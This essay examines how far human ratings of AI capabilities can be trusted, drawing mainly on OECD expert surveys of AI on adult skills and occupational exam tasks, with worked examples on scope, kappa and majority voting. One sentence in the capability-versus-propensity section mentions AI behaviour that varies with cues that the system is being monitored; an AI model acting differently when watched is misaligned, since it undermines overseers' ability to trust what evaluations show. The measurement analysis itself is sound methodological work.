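# How valid are human judgements about whether an AI system can do a task?

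## What does it mean to say that an AI system can do a task?

A capability rating is a person's judgement of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a stated task. It may be a yes or no, a level on a scale or a percentage. The person who gives it, the rater, may be an AI researcher, someone who does the task for a living or a member of the public. In a direct test, by contrast, someone runs a system on the task and scores the result.

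The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects ratings of AI capabilities to inform education policy. Staneva, in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, explains that the OECD wants to compare AI with human skills so that governments can see where machines may replace people and adapt schooling accordingly. Economists use ratings to estimate how exposed jobs are to AI. For example, *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the organisation's AI ratings onto occupations. Forecasters ask AI researchers when systems will be able to do tasks they can't yet do, and build timelines from the answers.

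An employee fills in a reimbursement form after a trip. She drove 240 kilometres in her own car, reimbursed at 30 cents a kilometre, and bought two dinners, one for €38 and one for €22. Her employer pays at most €30 for a dinner, so it owes her €72 for the driving plus €30 and €22 for the dinners, or €124 in total. Can AI work out this amount from the form? A careful rater could defend either answer, because the question leaves open which system it concerns, how much preparation the system gets, how many kinds of form it must handle, what counts as success, how often it must succeed, and what date the answer is for.

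### Five things the question leaves open

"AI" could refer to a bare language model (a program that continues text), to that model plus a tool that reads scanned receipts, or to a finished product with hidden instructions and content filters. A text-only model cannot read a photographed receipt, but adding a scanning tool removes that limit without changing the model. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) treat each of these as a different system and ask evaluators to name the one they are measuring. They use the analogy of a glass in a protective box, which is fragile with or without the box.

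The preparation allowance is the time, money and adaptation that raters should assume go into a system before it attempts the task. Someone who pastes the form into a chatbot does no preparation. A company with ten thousand forms a year might spend months fitting a system to its own rules. In 2016, when the OECD first asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its test of adult skills, the group settled on an allowance of one year and one million US dollars. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain in the methods chapter of the same OECD volume that this allowance clarified what rating "current" technology meant when no off-the-shelf system existed. Some experts in the 2021 follow-up thought the sum was unrealistic for commercial development.

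Task scope is the range of cases that one system must handle to count as able to do the task. The next form might have a hotel bill in yen, a missing receipt, or a manager's scribbled note waiving the dinner limit. A rater who pictures only the form above is answering a different question from one who pictures everything that reaches an accounts department. The OECD's experts disagreed in much this way over the adult skills test.

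We also need a standard for success. A total of €124 is right and €132, which ignores the dinner limit, is wrong. But we still have to decide whether a right total is enough if the system overlooks a duplicate receipt, and how many forms in a hundred must come out right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training affects reasoning in language models, counts a model as capable of solving a problem only if its chance of success reaches a set lower bound, which rules out lucky guesses. How high to set the bound depends on the use. An accounts department may want 99 forms in 100 to be correct, while a single success at producing something like hate speech may already be a worry.

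Whether an AI system can do a task also depends on when it was judged. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, published in 2025, rates AI on five-level scales, but the OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* says the ratings leave out reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A low rating on those scales therefore describes what AI could do two years ago, in 2024, and may not hold for today's systems.

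### What a capability is

People may agree on all five points and still mean different things by "can". Suppose the chatbot receives the form and replies with a summary of the trip but no total. One observer concludes it cannot do the task. Another thinks it would have produced the total if the request had been clearer. A third thinks it could learn the task from a few hundred old forms.

Researchers usually call what a system does by default its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish the two by cause. They attribute success that varies with the difficulty of the task to a capability, and behaviour that varies with incentives, such as cues that somebody is monitoring the system, to a propensity. On either view, the pleasant summary is weak evidence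 that the chatbot cannot add up the form.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, explain what it means for a model to be able to do something that it does not do by default. They adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human ability, that a person can do whatever she would do if she tried. Their definition is roughly that a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (a wording of the request, a choice of settings), it reliably succeeds on the cases where it "tries". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts this definition.

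An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. Calling this "trying" does not imply that the machine has a will. Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test: the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters for the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. On the reimbursement form, changing 240 kilometres to 250 should raise the total from €124 to €127, but changing "mileage" to "distance driven" should have no effect.

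The clause about trying is meant to exclude coincidence. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Memorised answers pose the same problem in practice, since a model's training data may include the test questions.

A tester who follows Harding and Sharadin runs many cases under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Two models may need different prompts, so a fair comparison tests each under the conditions that suit it best. The account also explains why refusal differs from inability. Safety training makes a model much less likely to try to produce hate speech, but usually doesn't change how often it succeeds when it tries.

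Harding and Sharadin concede several weaknesses in their account. Their behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions. For translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the half of the test that needs an irrelevant change can't be applied. The hardest case is a model whose safety training worked so perfectly that no prompt could get it to try the task. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of it, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin could repair this by requiring some action that the model is likely to take and that would amount to doing the task.

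A rater can establish that an AI system can do a task by finding one set of conditions under which it succeeds. Establishing that it can't would mean ruling out every set of conditions, including prompts that nobody has thought of. A rater who says "AI cannot do this" is therefore usually reporting that nobody has yet found a way to get AI to do it.

What a system could do after further training is a separate question. Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model, one that developers have trained further on new examples, as a new model with its own capabilities. But if very little training is enough, they take this as indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability. How to tell whether training created a capability or drew out an existing one is an open research problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that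 a better score after training does not by itself settle the question, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal framework for the distinction. The OECD's allowance of a year and a million dollars avoids the problem, but a "yes" may then mean only that a competent team could build a model that does the task, not that such a model exists.

Voudouris and colleagues, by contrast, regard a capability as a disposition, like fragility, which comes in degrees, so a yes or no is the wrong kind of answer. Just as an engineer measures fragility by finding the force at which an object breaks, an evaluator should measure a capability by varying the demands of the task and recording how the chance of success changes. They write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of the behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For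 reimbursement forms, π might include the number of receipts, the legibility of the handwriting and the number of rules that interact. The resulting curve could show, for example, the number of receipts at which accuracy drops below 95 per cent.

An average score does not show that curve. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this with the example of measuring the temperature of a cup of tea using eight makeshift thermometers, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five of the eight react, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5 per cent. This number rises with heat, but it also depends on which objects happened to be available, and it gives no basis for a claim about hotter tea.

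Their proposal needs a theory of what makes a task hard for AI, and they admit that no mature theory exists. Harding and Sharadin's definition is easier to apply to a single named task today. But the graded picture helps explain something the definition leaves unclear, which is why two raters may give opposite answers even when they know the same facts about a system and agree on how its accuracy falls on messy forms. A yes-or-no question forces each rater to choose a cutoff, and they may choose different ones.

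### Why ask people when tests exist

Often no test exists for a task. A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a scoring rule. Harding and Sharadin observe that most capabilities of interest don't have one, and they mention organising a particular person's calendar as a task too specific to have one. Handling one employer's travel forms is also too specific. The OECD reports a lack of formal assessments for social interaction and creativity, and uses expert judgement where they are missing.

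Existing benchmarks may not measure what a government needs to know. Baret and colleagues describe them as narrow, scattered and hard to combine into broad abilities that policy makers would recognise, and many allow no comparison with human performance. Other tasks cannot be run, either because the system does not exist yet, as in any forecast, or because the trial itself would be too dangerous, such as asking a model to design a viable virus.

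Expert ratings are expensive to collect, even though a survey of the public is cheap, so cost is a weaker reason for relying on human judgements than it seems. For a study of school science questions, the OECD's team approached 170 experienced computer scientists, and 18 completed the survey. The team offered some of them €800, and found that payment attracted experts better than an offer of co-authorship. Baret and colleagues conclude that repeating such a survey on a large scale would be very difficult, if feasible at all. The project then moved towards direct tests, partly because the experts kept citing test results to justify their ratings. Staneva therefore classes expert surveys as indirect measures, which ultimately depend on direct ones.

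A direct test is still not the capability itself. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score is an inference, and that it presupposes some theory of what being capable means. The simplest theory, which most AI evaluations adopt without stating it, treats the observed score as a true score plus random error:

observed score = true score + error

With people, the error tends to cancel out over many questions. This doesn't hold for AI systems, because the phrasing of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text each push the score in a systematic direction. Jo and Wilson therefore add a separate term for each influence. If a tester words a thousand reimbursement questions in the same unlucky way, the score can be off by the same amount on every one.

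### Construct, validity and reliability

A measurement's construct is the property it is meant to capture. For a capability rating, the construct is an AI system's capability, once the rating specifies the system, the preparation allowed, the scope of the task, the standard of success and the date. Construct validity is how well evidence supports interpreting the rating as a measure of that capability. Reliability is how consistent ratings are across raters, occasions or equivalent wordings.

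Ratings can be reliable without being valid. Fifty people who all tried the same weak chatbot two years ago may agree that AI cannot fill in the form, and all be wrong about current systems. It is harder for ratings to be valid without being reliable, because if raters contradict one another about the same system and the same task, some of them must be wrong.

Psychologists disagree about what validity requires. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three positions. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether evidence justifies the conclusions that people draw from a score, which is close to the definition above. Denny Borsboom sets a stricter standard, under which the property must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) define a construct by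 its place in a network of relations, so a measure of reasoning should rise and fall with measures of memory as theory predicts. Freiesleben favours Cronbach and Meehl's position for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess "reasoning" as an inner attribute. This problem is serious for broad constructs but less so for a question about travel forms, where the task itself supplies most of the meaning and Messick and Kane's standard is usually enough.

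To measure reliability between two raters, one could simply count how often they agree. The count flatters them, because raters who answer at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. (It can fall below 0 if raters agree less often than chance.) Suppose two raters judge 100 tasks, each says yes to 80 of them, and they agree on 70:

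| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 65 | 15 |
| Rater A: no | 15 | 5 |

The raters' 70 per cent agreement is barely above chance. Two people who each said yes to 80 per cent of tasks at random would both say yes on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of them and both say no on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are. If each rater had said yes to 50 tasks and they had still agreed on 70, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.40. When nearly everybody says yes to the tasks on a list, readers should therefore check the raw counts before concluding from a low kappa that the raters are unreliable.

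In the OECD's exploratory studies, agreement between the experts' ratings, measured by kappa, was generally low. Yet when the experts met to discuss their ratings, they mostly agreed about what AI could and could not do. Baret and colleagues attribute the mismatch largely to the experts knowing different parts of a fast-moving field, and to instructions that had not given them a common understanding of what they were rating.

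## How do raters decide how much a task includes?

In December 2021 the OECD asked eleven computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in PIAAC, its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. They largely agreed about the literacy questions. On numeracy, some thought AI could answer nearly everything and others thought it could answer almost nothing, although they described the technology similarly in discussion. The OECD attributed the split mainly to differing views of how much the task included. The ratings no longer describe current AI, since the study took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, but the OECD published enough detail about the raters for others to check its explanation of the split.

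### The 2021 study

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) gives the full account. In PIAAC's 57 literacy questions, adults find, combine and evaluate information in everyday texts such as job postings and emails. The 56 numeracy questions cover topics such as budgets, measurements and statistics in the news, and use tables, maps, graphs and photographs as well as text. Each question's difficulty level depends on how many adults answer it correctly. An adult at Level 2, for instance, has about a 67 per cent chance of answering a Level 2 question correctly.

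Six of the eleven raters had taken part in the OECD's 2016 pilot. Between them they worked on language processing, commonsense reasoning, machine learning, spatial reasoning, tutoring systems and the evaluation of AI. In September 2022 the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who rated only the numeracy questions, using revised instructions. Most of the published numeracy figures therefore draw on fifteen raters, and the literacy figures on eleven.

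According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, raters were told to consider only techniques already covered in the research literature and to assume a preparation allowance of one year and USD 1 million, the same as in 2016. They were also told to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions.

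Raters had two weeks to fill in an online survey, with space after each question to explain their answer. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each had a handout showing their own ratings beside the group's average, and they concentrated on the questions with the widest disagreement. The OECD then invited them to change their ratings, and nobody did.

For each test question, the survey asked how confident the rater was that AI could carry out the task. Raters could answer 0% (a firm no), 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75%, 100% (a firm yes) or "Don't know". An answer of 75% means the rater thinks AI can probably do the task, not that AI would get it right three times in four. A rater who was certain that a system would succeed on three-quarters of similar questions therefore had no obvious option to choose.

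### From ratings to majorities

The OECD turned these answers into votes. It counted 0% and 25% as no, counted 75% and 100% as yes, and left out "Maybe" and "Don't know". If more than half of the remaining votes were yes, it labelled the question solvable by AI. Suppose four raters answer 100%, two 75%, one "Maybe", one 25% and three 0%. The vote is six to four, so the question counts as solvable, just as it would if all eleven raters had voted yes.

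AI's score on each test was the share of questions with a majority of yes ratings. It was 80 per cent in literacy and 66 per cent in numeracy, excluding three questions in each test on which the ratings were tied.

To see how firm these majorities were, the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* also applied a stricter rule, under which at least two-thirds of the votes had to agree. Most literacy questions passed and most numeracy questions failed:

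| Difficulty of question | Literacy: questions | Literacy: two-thirds agree | Numeracy: questions | Numeracy: two-thirds agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Level 2 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 11 |
| Level 3 | 23 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 57 | 48 | 56 | 18 |

Requiring two-thirds of raters to agree, rather than a simple majority, can raise AI's score. On the hardest literacy questions, the score rises from 70 to 86 per cent, although the ratings are the same. The stricter rule drops three disputed questions, two of which had gone against AI, and leaves six yeses out of seven.

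On average, 78 per cent of voters sided with the majority on a literacy question and 62 per cent on a numeracy question. The numeracy figure is close to what chance would produce. About 13 of the 15 numeracy raters voted yes or no on a typical question. If 13 people vote by tossing coins, the larger side contains 61 per cent of them on average, because 13 votes cannot split evenly and the split is often wider than seven to six. For literacy, with about nine votes on a typical question, the equivalent figure is 64 per cent, so agreement there was well above chance.

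### Two camps behind one score

Most of the numeracy raters were highly consistent from one question to the next, but in opposite directions. Five of the fifteen had average ratings between 0 and 20 per cent, and four had averages between 80 and 100 per cent. Among the original eleven, the OECD counted four pessimists and four optimists. Every numeracy question received at least one firm rating of 0 per cent and at least one of 100 per cent. In literacy, by contrast, even the most pessimistic rater said yes to 46 per cent of the questions on which he took a side.

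The raters' personal averages also varied widely for numeracy. The OECD (2023) gives a standard deviation of 35.1 points for numeracy in 2021, compared with 14.5 to 17.3 in its literacy studies and a later study of school science questions. If half the raters had said 0% to everything and the other half 100%, the standard deviation would have been a little over 50.

Averaging the ratings conceals disagreement between raters. The mean is 50% when ten unsure raters all answer 50%, but also when five confidently answer 0% and five confidently answer 100%. In the second case, at least one group is wrong if everyone is answering the same question. The OECD warns in a note to *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*, its comparison of the two PIAAC studies, that averages near 50% can reflect disagreement rather than medium performance.

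Majority voting conceals it in a different way. A yes majority among the fifteen raters needed eight votes. The four optimists generally voted yes and the five pessimists generally voted no, so a yes result usually required four of the six raters in the middle. The published score of 66 per cent therefore largely reflects what those six thought. Many questions were decided by a single vote, and the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* concedes that some of the results may be arbitrary.

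The raters' disagreement matters because the OECD compared their combined score with the scores of human workers. Adults at Level 2 answer 52 per cent of the numeracy questions correctly, those at Level 3 answer 74 per cent and those at Level 4 answer 90 per cent. A score of 66 per cent puts AI above Level 2, and the OECD estimates that 27 per cent of workers use numeracy every day at or below that level. The most optimistic raters would have put AI above Level 4, and the most pessimistic would have put it below almost everybody. A minister who read only the combined score would not know that the panel had given two very different views of how AI compares with workers.

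Although the raters disagreed this much about numeracy, only 12 per cent of their numeracy answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know", compared with 20 per cent in literacy. Some raters gave less certain answers of 25% or 75%. When the OECD counted those answers as three-quarters of a vote, the number of numeracy questions with a simple majority fell from 53 to 42. But most raters had a definite view, so discarding the uncertain answers could not make the two groups agree.

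### Narrow and general readings

The raters' discussion of their answers showed that they had imagined different systems. Some treated each question, or each group of similar questions, as a separate problem and asked whether a team could build something to solve it. Others imagined one system that had to handle the whole test and similar questions not on it. Raters who took the first, narrower view generally gave higher ratings.

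The two readings differ in the way that "every lock has a key" differs from "one key opens every lock":

- Narrow: for each question, a team could build some system that answers it.
- General: a team could build some system that answers every question.

The general claim implies the narrow one, but not the reverse, so a rater can consistently accept the narrow claim and reject the general one. The OECD reports that both camps seemed to do this. They agreed that a collection of narrow systems could solve the numeracy test and that an AI with general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

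A question about a sales log-book shows how this agreement turned into opposite ratings. The log-book lists the miles that a saleswoman drove on her work trips, and the test asks what her employer owes her for the last one. The sum is simple:

reimbursement = miles × rate per mile + days × daily allowance

One group of raters gave the log-book question high ratings, arguing that developers could take a general question-answering system and train it further on many similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the log-book, but thought that solving all the other numeracy problems too, and combining the solutions in a single system, would take far more effort. They gave the question a low rating because they doubted that one system could handle the whole test.

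Neither group quite followed the instructions. The optimists ignored the request to imagine one system for the whole test. The pessimists imagined one system, but marked it down on the log-book question because they expected it to fail other questions. The OECD had asked for a separate rating of each question, so a system that could answer 40 of the 56 should have received 40 yeses and 16 noes. A rater who asks whether the system could do the whole test has little reason to vary the answer from question to question, which may be why some of the pessimists' averages were so close to zero.

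The raters had a similar argument about a literacy question that consists of a short newspaper article on a financial topic and two bar charts. Each chart ranks ten countries on a different indicator, and the reader has to name two countries whose values on one of the indicators fall within a given range. To do this, the reader has to pick the right chart, find the bars of the right length and read off the names, and can ignore the article. The raters split evenly on several questions with graphs, including this one.

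Everybody agreed that charts were hard for the AI of 2021. The optimists argued that a system could learn to read charts like these from enough examples, within the year and the million dollars. The pessimists had in mind a system that could answer arithmetic questions in ordinary language about any format, whether graph, photograph or table. They said that no such system existed and that building one would take breakthroughs that the budget could not fund.

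How a rater interpreted the scope therefore also determined how much they thought the preparation allowance could achieve. A million dollars might be plenty for a system that reads charts, but useless for one that nobody knew how to build. Some optimists suggested that more than USD 10 million would be enough to master the whole literacy test, while the pessimists answered that money was not the obstacle.

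With text, raters disagreed about how much understanding a question required. "Shallow" language processing looks for patterns, for instance by choosing the passage whose words best match those of the question, while "deep" processing works out what the words mean. Suppose a notice says "The pool closes at 8 pm on Sundays." Word matching is enough to answer "When does the pool close on Sundays?" but is unreliable for "Could I still go for a swim at nine on Sunday evening?", where the answer has to be inferred. Many of PIAAC's easier literacy questions repeat the wording of the text, so a rater thinking only of those questions could reasonably say yes based on shallow processing. A rater thinking of everything a literate adult can read would want deep processing, and would tend to say no.

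### Why asking for one system did not settle it

The OECD acknowledges that raters did not always follow the one-system rule. The wording of their instructions may be part of the reason. According to Baret and colleagues, the instructions described a team that would receive detailed information about the types of question in the test and then build a system "to work with such questions". "Such questions" could mean the 56 on the list or every question of that kind.

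A rater could follow the rule and still remain in the narrow camp. One of the optimists proposed training a separate program for each type of question and adding a classifier, a program that identifies the type and passes the question to the matching program. From the outside, this is a single system that takes the entire test, but the raters agreed that it would be limited to PIAAC and would stop working if the questions changed slightly. The camps disagreed less about the number of systems than about whether the system had to handle questions its builders had not seen, which the instructions did not cover.

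Other raters had other designs in mind. One who gave a mid-range rating suggested combining components for language, images, analogy and problem solving. Some gave AI low ratings because they thought the job needed a single model trained on many tasks and formats at once, and that kind of training was still immature. Developers have since taken that approach, and general-purpose models now read text, tables and images together. The objection about formats no longer applies, but a rater today still has to decide how many unfamiliar cases a "yes" covers.

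A task can also include more than its label suggests. One numeracy question asks how many bottles there are in a picture of packaged bottles. Counting is easy for a machine, but the packaging hides parts of the bottles, and raters gave AI its lowest rating on this question because they doubted that it would recognise them. Some raters also worried that clicking on an answer could be difficult for a computer. Seeing the picture and using a mouse don't count as numeracy when a person takes the test, but a rater has to decide whether the machine must be able to do them too.

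This may help to explain why the raters' majorities judged that AI could answer 67 per cent of the easiest numeracy questions but 75 per cent of those at Level 2. The easiest questions also attracted the most "Maybe" and "Don't know" answers, at 17 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the hardest. Questions that are easy for adults often involve counting things or recognising simple graphs and shapes, which was not what AI did best in 2021.

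### Was scope really the cause?

There is some reason to distrust the raters' explanation, because they discussed it just after seeing on paper how far their own ratings were from the average. People in that position may find it more comfortable to say they read the question differently than to admit they didn't know about those systems. However, the raters had already written down reasons during the survey, before they saw anyone else's answers, and the OECD drew on those comments as well. Its evidence linking the general reading to lower ratings is still loose, because it reports only that raters with that reading "tended to" give lower ratings and doesn't count how many raters held each reading.

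The best evidence comes from the six people who took part in both 2016 and 2021. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* gives the share of numeracy questions to which each said yes, leaving out the maybes:

| Rater | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
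| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus's rating fell by 68 points, while those of four of the others rose. He said that in 2021 he had assumed a more general system than before, one that would have to be as flexible as a person, and he did not think that AI had got worse. He gave the same reason for lowering his literacy ratings. His field was the same in both years, so a difference in expertise cannot explain the change. This is only one case and rests on his own account, but it suggests how large the effect of scope can be. The average of the repeat raters rises by 8 points between the two studies if Rus is included and by 24 if he is left out.

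The choice of raters even determined whether AI seemed to be improving. AI's numeracy score fell by 14 points between 2016 and 2021 when based on the majority vote of all raters in each study, a drop the OECD calls implausible. The score rose at every level of difficulty when based on the majority vote of the six raters who took part in both studies. On Level 3 questions, for example, it went from 54 to 93 per cent.

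Baret and colleagues' other explanation, that the raters knew different parts of the field, does not fit the two camps well. A language researcher who has missed recent progress in computer vision may underrate AI on questions with pictures, and this surely happens, but raters with similar backgrounds also disagreed. Yvette Graham, who works on dialogue systems and machine translation, gave the highest ratings in numeracy, while Rus, who also works on language, gave some of the lowest. Rus and Graesser were at the same university and both worked on tutoring systems, yet one said yes to 2 per cent of the questions and the other to 59 per cent.

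Raters who were more pessimistic about the numeracy test tended to be more pessimistic about the literacy test too. The OECD lists the raters in order of their average ratings, and for the eleven who rated both tests, the two orders have a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. If knowledge of particular fields were the main cause, one would expect different people to be optimistic about different tests, and mostly they weren't. The cause could be a habit of reading questions broadly or, equally, a general scepticism about AI, which raters would be less likely to mention in a meeting about test questions.

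A third explanation is that the raters were less familiar with AI work on numeracy. The literacy questions resembled SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark that the raters knew well. AI research on mathematics had concentrated on proving theorems and on word problems, which look little like a log-book or a map. Raters tended to base their answers on test results they knew, and they knew fewer for numeracy. This probably helps to explain why numeracy was harder to rate than literacy. But unfamiliarity alone should have made the numeracy raters more hesitant than the literacy raters, and they were less hesitant.

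The results of the 2016 pilot are closer to what a lack of information would produce. About half of the numeracy questions had three or more uncertain answers, compared with 18 per cent in 2021, yet the average majority was larger than in 2021, at 74 per cent. The OECD suggests that raters in 2016 were unsure but broadly agreed because they had little research to argue about, and that newer results later gave them reasons to disagree confidently. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the raters' own view that AI's numeracy had hardly changed over those five years and that companies had shown little interest in problems of this kind. Important benchmarks for mathematical reasoning appeared only in 2021.

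Disagreement about scope cannot explain all of the variation either. The four specialists who rated numeracy in 2022 had clearer instructions and agreed about how general the system should be, but their averages still had a standard deviation of 24 points, for reasons related to the time frame. That figure is imprecise with only four raters. The OECD had changed both the instructions and the type of expert, so the drop from 35 points cannot be attributed to either change alone. Scope probably caused much of the split in 2021, while general optimism or pessimism about AI and knowledge of particular systems probably contributed amounts that the study cannot separate.

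### An experiment that could separate the causes

A researcher could separate the effect of task scope from the effects of raters' knowledge, field and optimism by randomly assigning raters to one of two sets of instructions. One group would judge, for each question, whether a team could build a system to answer that question alone. The other group would consider a single system that must also answer new questions of the same kind, and would rate its chance of success on each question. Half of each group would receive the same summary of recent benchmark results. The researcher would record everyone's field beforehand and ask a few general questions about AI progress to measure their optimism.

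If scope caused the disagreement, the two camps should largely disappear within each group, and a wide gap should open between the groups. If the raters' explanation was a rationalisation, both groups would contain optimists and pessimists in similar numbers. If raters disagreed because some didn't know about recent results, the summary would bring ratings closer together under both sets of instructions. If expertise mattered, ratings would differ between fields, most of all on questions with pictures. If temperament mattered, ratings would be linked to answers to the general questions.

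The experiment could be small. If ratings within each group were as spread out as they were in 2021, about 13 raters per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 40-point difference between the two sets of instructions at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The OECD's survey on school science questions had 33 respondents, including graduate students, which would have been enough. Detecting the smaller effects of expertise or of the benchmark summary would take more people.

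A simpler version would ask every rater whether a team could build a system that answers a given test question, and whether it could build one system that answers that question and others like it. A pessimist who said yes to the first and no to the second would confirm the OECD's explanation, and one who said no to both would count against it. However, seeing the two questions side by side may prompt raters to draw a distinction they would not otherwise have made, which could make scope look more important than it was.

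## How does the description of a task change its rating?

The raters in the PIAAC study could read every test question in full. A work task is harder to describe completely, and whoever writes the description has to decide what to leave out. In July and September 2022, the OECD asked experts to rate AI on tasks such as welding a joint, giving a manicure and helping a patient out of bed. Some descriptions included detailed instructions and technical drawings, while others were brief.

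The tasks came from exams that people take to qualify for an occupation. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman expected such concrete tasks to reduce arguments about scope, because a machine that passes has done something typical of the job, whatever else it can or can't do. The project included long and short descriptions to find out how much information raters need.

### The July study

Twelve computer scientists rated 13 tasks from six occupations and nine German and American exams, using the same scale as in the PIAAC study. For example, dental assistants fill in a table of the groups of teeth, office assistants analyse customer complaints and email the results to their manager, and nurses move a patient who is paralysed on one side from bed to wheelchair and back. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that the instructions allowed "reasonable advance preparation"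 and asked raters to judge the finished result. Raters could therefore assume that someone had converted the materials into a form suited to a machine.

Average ratings ranged from 10 to 92 per cent. At least seven of the twelve experts agreed that AI could do four tasks and could not do five others. Kalamova calls this full consensus, though seven out of twelve is a bare majority. The experts split on the remaining four tasks, which were the manicure, a weld, a 3D computer model and an office task.

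Unlike some of the numeracy raters, none of the 12 experts accepted or rejected nearly everything. One averaged 30 per cent across the 13 tasks, another 73, and the other ten between 40 and 60. Concrete tasks may have helped prevent such extremes, as Staneva and colleagues had hoped. But the list also mixed very easy tasks with very hard ones, which by itself pulls each person's average towards the middle.

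### Were the short tasks easier, or did they only look easier?

Most tasks with short descriptions received higher ratings than those with long ones. In cosmetology, the experts' ratings averaged 35% for a manicure, which was described briefly, and 19% for chemical waving (perming hair), which was described thoroughly. This gap would result if eight of the twelve experts rated the manicure one step higher on the scale than chemical waving, for example at 50% instead of 25%.

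One of Kalamova's two explanations is that a short description hides difficulty. In the long product design task, candidates have to modify a kitchen tool, calculate missing dimensions and make their own design decisions. In the short one, they have to produce a 3D solid model of an unspecified object. A rater who reads only the short version sees none of the steps where a machine might fail.

The other explanation is that the short tasks really were easier. Chemical waving means wrapping hair around rods on a person's head and applying chemicals, and robots handle flexible materials like hair badly. A manicure arguably involves less risk and dexterity.

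The July study cannot tell these explanations apart, because each task appeared at only one length:

16 points = difference in difficulty between the tasks + effect of the descriptions

The descriptions could account for all or none of the 16-point difference. They could even have favoured chemical waving, if the manicure was easier by more than 16 points.

Description length also varied with the task's source and with how long the task takes. The manicure and the unnamed 3D model both came from exam outlines published by NOCTI, an American test provider, while the kitchen tool came from a full German exam paper. Some of the practical assignments take candidates several hours, and longer tasks need longer descriptions. A dental question such as "Name two ways of performing a sensitivity test" is short but needs no further detail. A machine can look up the answer, so a high rating for that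 question doesn't suggest that its brevity misled anyone.

To distinguish between the explanations, a researcher could describe every task at two lengths and randomly choose which version each rater sees. Some raters would see a short description of the manicure and a long one of chemical waving, and others the reverse. If short descriptions hide difficulty, a task should score higher when its description is short. If the tasks that originally had short descriptions were easier, both versions of a task should score alike, and the manicure should still score higher than chemical waving.

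The OECD could have tested the effect of description length with its existing raters. Twelve raters each rating 13 tasks would give 156 ratings, or 78 at each of two lengths. If ratings had a standard deviation of about 35 points after adjusting for differences between tasks and between raters, the test would have had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 16 points.

Adding detail to a description can change the task. "Create a 3D solid model" covers both a cup and a car, but a longer description has to specify one. If it specifies the cup, the rating should go up, because the rater no longer has to allow for the car. A careful experiment would therefore need several long versions of each short description, sampled from the tasks it could mean, and would compare their average rating with the short description's rating. It could also include a version padded with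 irrelevant words, to separate the effect of length from the effect of information.

Researchers who test AI on real work have the same problem. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) includes a check on how much of a task a concrete example covers and whether it leaves out essential parts. The tasks are one-line descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupational tasks. An example that only requires a written plan may poorly represent a task that involves physical work.

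### What raters fill in

When a task description leaves out details, raters fill them in themselves, so their ratings partly reflect their own additions. Experts who rated the 3D model task had to decide whether to picture something like a cup or something like a car. Some searched the internet for explanations of metalworking, cosmetic and nursing procedures.

The experts also had to imagine where each task would be done. In the discussion, they distinguished controlled settings such as factories, where objects arrive in the same place every time, from less predictable ones such as homes. A robot that welds well on a car production line may fail at a one-off job. Raters could also make different assumptions about how far an employer would rebuild the workplace to suit the machine.

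Some raters pictured a general-purpose machine and others a specialised one, as the numeracy raters had. This time raters also considered cost, since a specialised machine might do the job well but cost more than a human worker. The survey question was only whether AI could carry out the task, so a rater who said no because of the price could agree on every technical point with one who said yes.

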